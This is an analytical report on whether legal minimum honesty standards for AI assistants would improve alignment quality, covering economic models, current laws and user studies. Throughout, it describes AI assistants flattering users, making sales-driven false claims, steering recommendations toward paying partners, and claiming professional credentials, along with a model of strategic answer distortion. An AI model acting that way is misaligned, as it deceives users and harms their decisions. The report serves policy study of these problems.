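# Would minimum honesty standards for AI assistants raise or lower alignment quality across the market?

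## What is a minimum honesty standard, and what would count as raising quality?

A minimum honesty standard is a proposed legal rule that would ban companies from selling AI assistants that exceed a set limit on deceiving users, flattering them, or serving a hidden commercial interest. AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks given in ordinary language. Economists call such rules minimum quality standards, or floors. Quality here means alignment quality, or how far an assistant tells the truth and serves its user's interests.

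In economic theory, a floor can raise or lower average quality. It removes the worst products, but it also changes what the remaining companies do. They may make their products better or worse. New companies may decide not to enter, and prices may change so that some people stop buying. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled an industry where a floor leads even the sellers above it to raise their quality, and more people buy. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* models two firms whose products differ in style as well as quality. In that model, the better firm lowers its quality in response to the floor, and the market average may fall.

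### Floors and their alternatives

A floor is a legal rule that bars the sale of any product below a set quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes such a standard as measuring quality directly but making no distinctions above the line, so a product that barely passes has the same legal standing as an excellent one.

Mandatory disclosure requires makers to publish their scores but lets low-scoring products stay on sale. Certification offers a label to products verified to score above a threshold, and products without the label can still be sold. Liability lets any product onto the market but makes the company pay for harm afterwards. For example, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that could make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care.

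A minimum standard is the only one of these tools that directly forbids a sale. Dranove and Jin note that disclosure has no direct effect on entry, though bad scores may eventually drive a seller out. They add that economists have long debated whether minimum standards serve to assure quality, control entry, or both. Hayne Leland gave the classic analysis in 1979. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, he found that a minimum standard can be beneficial but conceded that certification would probably do better, since it could leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

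### A limit on false statements

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant whether a ticket is refundable, and the assistant has just retrieved fare rules that prohibit refunds. It meets a minimum honesty standard if it answers "no" and fails if it promises a full refund. If the airline changed its rules an hour ago but has not updated the page, an assistant that repeats the page makes an error but does not lie.

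In people, intention separates a lie from an error, but intention is hard to establish in a language model. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), which introduced the idea of a truthfulness standard for AI, avoids this problem by defining AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for. For instance, if a company trains a sales assistant on its sales figures, training may favour false claims that sell, even if nobody meant to deceive. The paper also proposes a broader category that is easier to judge, the negligent falsehood, which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The refund promise is negligent because the fare rules were at hand, but the answer from the stale page is not.

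Evans and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty in the narrow sense. An honest system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one avoids asserting what is false. If a rule covered only belief, a company could comply by training a system to hold convenient false beliefs and report them sincerely. In the term "minimum honesty standard", "honesty" covers both. Evans and colleagues suggest that standards for AI could be more precise than those for people and could rise over time, with institutions that evaluate systems before and after release.

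Their paper acknowledges that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship and propaganda. It also acknowledges that regulation could go too far, and that a mandatory standard, unlike an optional one, could price some people out. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Truthfulness Standards and Credibility*, adds that a company facing such a standard has to satisfy the judges, and that the cheapest way may be to train for credibility instead of truth. The idea has nonetheless moved towards law. The Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell later proposed a legal duty to design truth-telling AI, according to *How to Ensure AI Tells You the Truth*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

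Any such limit needs a number and a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) says a regulator should keep non-compliant providers out and compliant ones in, and assumes that the regulator can judge a model only by its outputs. Small tests do both badly. Suppose the law allows negligent falsehoods in 1% of answers, and the regulator asks 100 questions and fails any assistant that gives two or more such answers. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about one time in eleven, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about two times in five. With 10,000 questions and the same 1% limit, both mistakes become very rare.

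### A limit on sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user says they have quit their job to open a café and asks for an opinion on their plan, which leaves rent out of the budget. An assistant passes a standard against sycophancy if it praises the menu and then explains that the café would lose money once it paid rent. It fails if it only calls the plan exciting, even though that answer may contain no false statements and would pass a standard that limited only those.

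Much therefore depends on how sycophancy is defined. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) objects that existing definitions focus too much on factual error, and sets three conditions instead: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the answer moves towards that cue, and the move sacrifices independent judgement or a correction the user needed. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count on their own. The café answer meets all three conditions. A bare ban on flattery is harder to apply, a complaint Popular AI (2026) makes in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* about a New York law that will bar chatbots from flattering minors.

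A minimum standard of this kind would apply whatever causes the flattery. Most accounts attribute flattery to training, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could also have a strategic reason for it if users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones.

### A rule that payments may not shape answers

A user asks where to keep some savings. One bank offers 4.5% interest and pays the assistant's maker nothing. Another offers 3.8% on otherwise identical terms and pays the maker $50 for each new customer. The assistant passes if it recommends the 4.5% account, and fails if it ranks the 3.8% account first because of the commission. Here too, every sentence in the failing answer may be true. If the maker cooperates, a tester could ask the same question with and without the commission and compare the recommendations.

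The commission creates a conflict of interest because the maker gains from an answer that is worse for the user. When lawyers and trustees face such conflicts, a fiduciary duty legally requires them to put the client's interest before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the core of this duty, loyalty, to developers of assistants. Under its version, they may not put their own interests or those of third parties before users' interests. This covers payments, but also design choices that keep people engaged or subscribed when that is bad for them. Those choices would be much harder to test because a tester cannot remove a company's incentive to keep its customers.

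### Four yardsticks for the whole market

Whether a minimum standard raises quality depends on how quality is measured. The quality of the worst assistant on sale matters most to people who choose carelessly or have little choice. The quality of the best one shows whether the leading companies are still improving. The use-weighted average weights each regulated assistant by its share of use. The population average covers everyone who might use an assistant, including people who go without or turn to an unregulated one.

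A single floor can raise some of these and lower others. Suppose there are 100 people and three regulated assistants, scored from 0 to 100. Assistant A scores 90 and has 30 users, B scores 60 and has 40, and C scores 30 and has 20. The other 10 people use an unregulated assistant, perhaps from a foreign website, that scores 20. The government then sets a floor of 50. A's maker pays for the compliance tests out of its budget for honesty work, and A's score falls to 85. C's maker can either withdraw C, in which case 5 of its users move to B and 15 to the unregulated assistant, or improve C to exactly 50 and keep all 20.

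| Yardstick | Before the floor | C withdrawn | C improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on sale | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Best on sale | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Use-weighted average | 63.3 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| Population average | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The use-weighted average rises most when C disappears, which is also the only case in which the population average falls. A regulator who looked only at products on the legal market would report a gain of nearly seven points and miss the people who had left that market. A gets worse, so its 30 users lose 5 points each, but the 5 people who move from C to B gain 30 points each, and the two effects cancel at 150 points. The population average falls because the other 15 C users move to the unregulated assistant and lose 10 points each. It would have risen if at least 9 of C's 20 users had moved to B.

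People who stop using assistants altogether are harder to score. In a 1961 article on occupational licensing, Thomas Moore wrote that a case for licensing must show that incompetent practitioners do more harm than going without the service. By the same test, if the 15 people had stopped using assistants, the population average would have risen only if whatever they relied on instead, such as a search engine or a friend, served them better than C's score of 30. Giving non-users a score of zero would assume, without evidence, that the floor had made them worse off.

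### The economic vocabulary

Models of floors turn on how products differ, what quality costs, and what buyers can see.

Products are vertically differentiated when they differ in a quality that every buyer wants more of, such as a phone's battery life, and horizontally differentiated when they differ in features on which tastes vary, such as style or brand. Honesty looks vertical, but perhaps not entirely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI should behave in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, far more often than most other values, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. The 49% is rough because the answers were short and the two human coders agreed only moderately. A minimum standard that adopted one of these meanings would set a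 style as well as a level of quality.

Firms also adjust their quality in response to their rivals. Qualities are strategic complements if a firm raises its quality when a rival does, and strategic substitutes if it lowers its quality instead. The pessimistic result in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* arises when qualities are strategic substitutes.

Meeting a minimum standard can add fixed costs, which are the same however many people use the product, and per-user costs, which grow with each user, as when an assistant runs extra computation to check its answers. If training a model to meet the standard costs $10 million, a company with 10 million users pays $1 per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays $100. Fixed costs therefore weigh most on small companies and potential entrants. In Ronnen's model, where better quality adds only to fixed costs, a minimum standard also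 lowers the price for a given quality, because it makes the products more alike and so firms compete harder. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2011) cites earlier work by Crampes and Hollander showing that this need not happen when quality also raises the cost of each unit.

A credence attribute is a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Anyone can notice that an assistant is slow, but the user who opened the 3.8% account never sees what the assistant would have recommended without the commission. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds the same difficulty in new services such as AI legal assistants, and notes that some companies make it worse by exaggerating what their products can do.

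When buyers can't tell good products from bad, they won't pay extra for good ones, and sellers of good products may give up. Economists call this a market for lemons. This problem can't justify a minimum standard by itself. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger modelled competitive markets of this kind and found that a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable.

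## Which honesty rules already bind AI assistants?

As of December 2026, no law sets a minimum honesty score for AI assistants. Most rules in force require companies to disclose certain facts, usually that users are talking to a machine. A smaller group forbids deceptive or manipulative conduct, but in broad terms that courts and regulators must interpret case by case.

### Duties to tell users something

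The widest disclosure duty is in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI assistants have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says this delay did not cover the disclosure duty. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*.

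This duty does not require the assistant's answers to be true. The travel assistant that promises a refund the fare rules don't allow still complies, as long as the user knows it is an AI.

American states have passed many rules of the same kind. In 2026 legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills, and governors signed 16, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission on technology. Most require reminders that the chatbot is not human, procedures for users in crisis, and annual reports. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a law firm's survey, reports that Maine requires disclosure when a reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a person, while Utah generally requires it only when the consumer clearly asks. For sensitive services, such as financial, health and legal ones, Utah requires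 companies to disclose prominently without being asked. Washington and Connecticut require companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user, to repeat the disclosure every three hours, or every hour for minors.

Many of these laws exempt customer-service bots and other business tools. JCOTS reports a concern that the exemptions in California's law, which several other states copied, may also cover mainstream providers.

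The most relevant disclosure rule for conflicts of interest is in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since 2022, the directive has banned outright showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher ranking. Legislators wrote this rule for search engines and shopping sites before ChatGPT existed, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an answer in a conversation. If it does, the savings assistant from the earlier example could still rank the 3.8% account above the 4.5% one, provided it disclosed the commission.

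### Bans on deception and manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain systems, with the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

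The harm condition excludes a lot of everyday dishonesty. A user who puts $10,000 in the 3.8% account earns $70 a year less than they would in the better one. Few people would call that significant harm to one person, although a regulator could try to argue that the combined losses of a large group are significant.

European consumer law sets a lower bar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions likely to change a consumer's decision, even if the harm is small, and it applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed to replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and adds new rules. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The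 Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the switch to a regulation would let the Commission itself investigate some cross-border infringements, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

The proposal also covers automated systems that make contracts for consumers. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš), an article in the Czech trade press, reports that consumers would choose on first use whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a set price), or none. The company would also have to give the consumer information, so that shopping agents do not become "double agents". The draft therefore addresses the conflict of interest at least partly through disclosure. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and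 Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users.

In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The test could cover a hidden commission, since most savers would want to know about it.

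The FTC has so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such an investigation may end without a finding on whether the assistants' answers are honest.

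State attorneys general have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led average consumers to believe it had clinical expertise and accuracy. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Much of the alleged deception in these suits concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, and a company could answer such a claim by advertising more modestly without changing the assistant. Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies concerns the product's own behaviour, because a chatbot named "Emilie" presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry.

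### State limits on how chatbots behave

Several states now ban false claims to professional status. Tennessee bans companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nevada also bans them from programming a chatbot to suggest it can provide professional mental health care. These rules are narrow but easy to test, since a regulator can ask the chatbot whether it is a therapist.

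Rules on manipulation mostly protect minors. From January 2027, Washington will require companies to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" when they have reason to believe that a companion chatbot's user is a minor. Wiley Connect interprets this as covering praise that prolongs a conversation, which makes it one of the few rules that address sycophancy, along with New York's coming ban on flattering minors. Connecticut's law, in effect since October 2026, forbids companies to offer a chatbot that falls below industry standards for preventing manipulative engagement techniques. This is formally a minimum quality standard, but the industry sets the level, so the law may remove a lagging chatbot from the market without giving other companies a reason to improve theirs.

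Penalties are high enough to matter to a small company. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day under its law on AI companions. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Advertising has received less attention. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups have written a model bill that would stop companies from using chats to target ads, and legislators have introduced it in several states. The bill would only restrict how companies use what users say, so a bank could still pay to appear in an assistant's answers unless another rule prohibited it.

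Federal pressure partly explains the focus on minors. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of it. The order also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. A state limit on false statements would be hard to attack on that ground, but a limit on flattery looks more open to challenge because flattery often consists of true remarks, as in the example of the café owner whose menu deserved the praise. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill before Congress, would block states from legislating on the matters covered by its own rules for minors.

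The Constitution may also limit what states can do. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's answers count as speech under the First Amendment, and whether users have a right to receive them. JCOTS advises Virginia to regulate design features instead of content. One of its options would require companies to offer a default model "with limited sycophancy", but JCOTS doesn't propose a way to measure sycophancy.

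### Rules about the truth of answers

Two governments have gone beyond banning deception and asked for truthful output. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only large language models, the technology behind AI assistants, that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency cancels for non-compliance.

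The order sets a condition for selling to the federal government, but it does not specify an acceptable error rate. A company that fails the condition loses federal contracts but can keep selling the same assistant to everyone else. The order might still affect the wider market if companies find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers than a separate one for the government.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. An earlier draft would have required the content itself to be true and accurate. Under the final text, a provider can comply by showing that it has taken such steps, even if its assistant still makes mistakes. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values",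 which shows the risk of letting a state decide what counts as true.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from manipulating users emotionally, misleading them into unreasonable decisions, or making addiction a design goal. These prohibitions could cover extreme flattery. Providers would also have disclosure duties, such as reminding users that they are talking to an AI.

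### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Some scholars think that bans on particular kinds of deception will always leave gaps, and propose that the makers of assistants should owe users a fiduciary duty. The idea goes back to the American law professor Jack Balkin, who argued in 2016 that digital companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. No such duty covers assistants today, according to Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026).

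*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues in detail that AI companies can owe users a fiduciary duty. The company controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Users can't inspect the training or check whose interests it served, and they come to depend on the assistant as they confide in it. These facts make users vulnerable, but a fiduciary duty also requires the company to undertake to act in their interest. The paper argues that companies do this by designing assistants to seem attentive and concerned, which invites people to rely on them. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not cancel that undertaking. The paper concludes that a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information.

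A company with a conflict of interest would then have to eliminate it, neutralise it, or stop acting for the user in that matter. Erickson would sometimes accept disclosure instead. For example, an assistant that advises on small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders had funded its maker.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the main objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that company directors already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders, so they can't also be loyal to users if the company makes money by keeping users engaged or selling access to them. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That seems legally right, but the company would still have an incentive to test how much disloyalty it can get away with. Users rarely see the better answer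 they might have received, so a court would seldom hear about a breach.

Loyalty would also be hard to use as a minimum standard. The paper argues that developers have such wide discretion that their duties must be open-ended. An open-ended duty can cover tricks that nobody foresaw, but a company can't test before launch whether it has met that duty. The paper also doesn't settle who would owe the duty when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

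### How much of this is a floor?

The table groups the main rules by what they require. It leaves out rules that protect only minors, except Connecticut's, which is the closest to a minimum honesty standard.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it demands | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Disclosure |
| State chatbot disclosure laws | Many in force | The same, sometimes repeated every few hours | Disclosure |
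| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | No manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm | Ban with a high bar |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | No misleading practices; disclose paid rankings | Ban and disclosure |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | No deceptive interfaces; controls and information for users of buying agents | Ban and disclosure |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | No deceptive claims or omissions that matter to consumers | Ban |
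| Connecticut SB 5 | In force | Meet industry standards against manipulating minors | Floor set by the industry |
| US "truth-seeking" order | Applies to federal purchases | Truthful answers that admit uncertainty | Buyer's condition |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Take steps to improve accuracy | Duty of effort |

The bans resemble floors because they make some conduct illegal, but nobody has to measure an assistant before it goes on sale. In practice they work more like liability, because a regulator acts after a complaint and a court decides whether the conduct was illegal. Of the three bad answers in the earlier examples, the false refund promise could break consumer law in both Europe and the United States. The hidden commission probably could too, although disclosure might make it legal. The flattering answer about the café would probably be legal in both places if the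 user was an adult and the company gained nothing from the plan.

None of these rules sets a measurable threshold, such as a maximum share of false answers or a limit on how often an assistant may change a correct answer under pressure. The AI Act comes closest in Article 15, which requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the Act doesn't say what level is appropriate, and most general-purpose assistants aren't classed as high-risk. The start date for these requirements has also moved to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

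## Does the market already reward honest assistants?

If honesty wins customers, companies have a reason to make honest assistants without a law requiring it. A minimum standard is most useful when users misjudge how honest an assistant is, or when dishonest answers harm someone other than the user.

Suppose a company could add a fact-checking step that costs $3 per user per year and saves the average user $10 in bad decisions. If users notice the full benefit, the company can charge $5 more, and both sides gain. If they notice only $2 of it, the company would lose at least $1 per user, so it leaves the step out even though the benefit exceeds the cost. It does the same if users get only $2 of the benefit and the other $8 goes to people who aren't its customers. In both cases, a minimum standard could produce a gain that the market doesn't.

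Users may also know that an assistant flatters them and like it anyway. If someone values the pleasure of agreement at $12 a year and knowingly accepts bad decisions that cost them $10 a year, a rule that removed the flattery would leave them worse off by their own judgement. Evidence that people choose flattering assistants therefore doesn't justify a minimum honesty standard until it is clear why they choose them.

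### What users choose

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that users favour flattery. The researchers first found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and saw an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or agreed with most human readers, who thought the narrator was wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an assistant. The flattering version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other did so less often.

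People rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the assistant more. Their stated intention to use it again was 13% higher.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), each of 500 participants talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant as the one they most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. All three had the same instructions on tone and style, so the preference was for agreement and not just for good manners. People who chose the affirming assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. At least some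 users, then, seem to choose flattery for comfort, without believing the advice is better.

An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points the other way. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary AI model, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points.

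Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it for a later decision, though the evidence for this is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Companies could evidently build more flattering assistants but have not. The comparison covers only first replies and weights all models equally, regardless of use, so it can't show whether average sycophancy weighted by use has changed.

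Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a way to reconcile these results, because they tested both more and less flattery than usual. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, or to get feedback on emails they had written.

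Users rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the two sycophantic versions did no better than the uninstructed one. With roughly 50 people per version in each task, the experiment could have missed small differences.

| Study | What it compared | Subject | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Usual flattery against less | Personal conflicts | Users preferred the usual level |
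| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming against neutral and challenging | Personal dilemmas | Most chose the affirming version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usual flattery against more | Economic and social decisions | Users slightly preferred the usual level |
| Naveed and Fain | Usual flattery against less and more | Policy debates and emails | Less cost approval; more gained nothing |

The results are compatible if users like a moderate amount of flattery and today's assistants already supply about that much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, writing that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point". The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel may want support, while someone choosing investments wants to make money. But subject can't be the whole explanation, because Naveed and Fain found that cutting flattery lowered approval even in conversations about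 policy and emails.

If this reading is right, competition will not push companies toward ever more flattery, but it also gives them no reason to reduce it. Assistants are not very honest at present, considering that the uninstructed model gave up so many correct answers under pressure.

A minimum standard might help because it would bind every company at once. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and one cuts flattery below the level users like best. If 10% of its users find the new version cold and switch, it loses 5 million users to its rival. If the law makes both companies cut flattery, neither loses users to the other. Some people might still stop using assistants or switch to an unregulated one.

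### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made the model openly fawning. The company soon withdrew the update, as The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) recounts. According to Cheng and Reshidi, OpenAI partly blamed its heavy reliance on users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of answers.

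Such ratings record how users feel about an answer when they first read it. The café owner from the earlier example might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls the plan exciting, and discover only months later that the plan left out the rent. No rating would link that loss to the answer. A company that trains on these ratings can therefore make its assistant more flattering without intending to.

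The withdrawal shows that public reaction can quickly correct gross flattery. It is weaker evidence that public reaction can correct milder flattery, because users could easily recognise this version's behaviour.

A company can also lose goodwill by taking away a model that people find warm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. The protests are weak evidence of demand for sycophancy, because the restored model was not the update OpenAI had withdrawn earlier, and users may have missed GPT-4o's style or simply its familiarity.

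### Do users misjudge honesty?

The clearest sign of misjudgement in the experiments is which assistants people trusted. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the uninstructed one, although it was far better at sticking to correct answers. But the participants were debating opinions and editing emails, so they had little chance to see the difference in accuracy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people put more trust in the assistant that told them they were right. In the experiment with the written dispute, most human readers disagreed with that assistant.

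Conlon and Schwardmann found that users cope with flattery better than most experts expected. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% predicted that talking to an AI would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, the ordinary model brought the two groups closer together by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Even the more sycophantic version did not drive people further apart than they would have been without AI.

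Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users discount for the level of flattery they are used to, as a reader might discount a glowing job reference. When the researchers raised the slant above that level, people did not fully adjust, and the two groups converged less. People who used AI at least weekly seemed less misled than others.

If users already correct for the average slant toward flattery, ordinary sycophancy does less damage than its frequency suggests, which weakens the case for a minimum standard. But if they apply the same discount to every assistant, a company that removes the slant gets no credit for it, which strengthens the case. Its users will read sincere praise as flattery until they learn otherwise, and they may never learn if they can't see how honest the assistant is. Economists have separate models for markets in which buyers can't observe quality.

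### Do other people pay for flattery?

When an assistant tells someone they were right in a quarrel, some of the harm may fall on the other person. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had seen flattering answers were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28% for the written dispute and 10% for conflicts from their own lives. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

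These were intentions, and nobody recorded whether people actually apologized. In the written dispute, the alternative answer sided with readers who thought the narrator was wrong, so some of the gap may come from good advice making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments had no control group without AI advice. In a further test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. After a single conversation, the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less.

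Ibrahim and colleagues did find a small harm to users. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who regularly discussed personal matters with the affirming assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

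So there is reason to suspect that flattery harms third parties, but the evidence is thin. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking what happens to both sides of a conflict. It is easier to argue that false statements harm others, since a user who is told something false about a medicine or a neighbour may repeat it.

### Why a company might flatter users who want the truth

The experiments treat flattery as something users enjoy. Cheng and Reshidi show mathematically that a company could gain from flattery even if users cared only about accuracy. In their model, the user doesn't know how reliable the assistant is on a given topic. The company has advertised high reliability on another topic, such as mathematics, and wants the assistant to appear equally reliable on this one.

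Suppose the café owner expects a new kitchen to cost $20,000 and asks an assistant, whose evidence points to $30,000. If the assistant were as reliable as advertised, it would give that evidence 80% of the weight and the owner's guess 20%, and would answer $28,000. But this assistant is less reliable on building costs, so its evidence deserves only half the weight and its honest answer is $25,000.

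If the owner never checks, the company does best by exaggerating. Reliable assistants give answers far from the user's guess because they have good evidence, so an answer far from the guess looks expert. The company does best to stretch each departure from the guess until its assistant's answers vary as widely as a reliable one's would. With these weights, that means multiplying each departure by the square root of 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.26, which turns $25,000 into about $26,300. If the owner checks every answer, exaggerating hurts the company more, so the best multiplier falls to about 1.09 and the answer to about $25,500.

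People rarely check everything, and they may well check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Each check tends to hurt a less reliable assistant, even an honest one, because its answers are usually further from the truth. In the kitchen example, an average check would cut the owner's odds that the assistant is as reliable as advertised by about a quarter. Answers near $20,000 attract fewer checks, so the company gains by moving its answers towards that figure. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company's best policy includes answers that are closer to the user's guess than the honest ones. The owner might then hear $23,000, which gives them no pleasure, when they would have been better off with the truth.

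Cheng and Reshidi prove that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check its answers. More careful users would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it. A regulator's test could help because users tend to accept unsurprising answers without checking them, and the test can examine those answers as closely as surprising ones.

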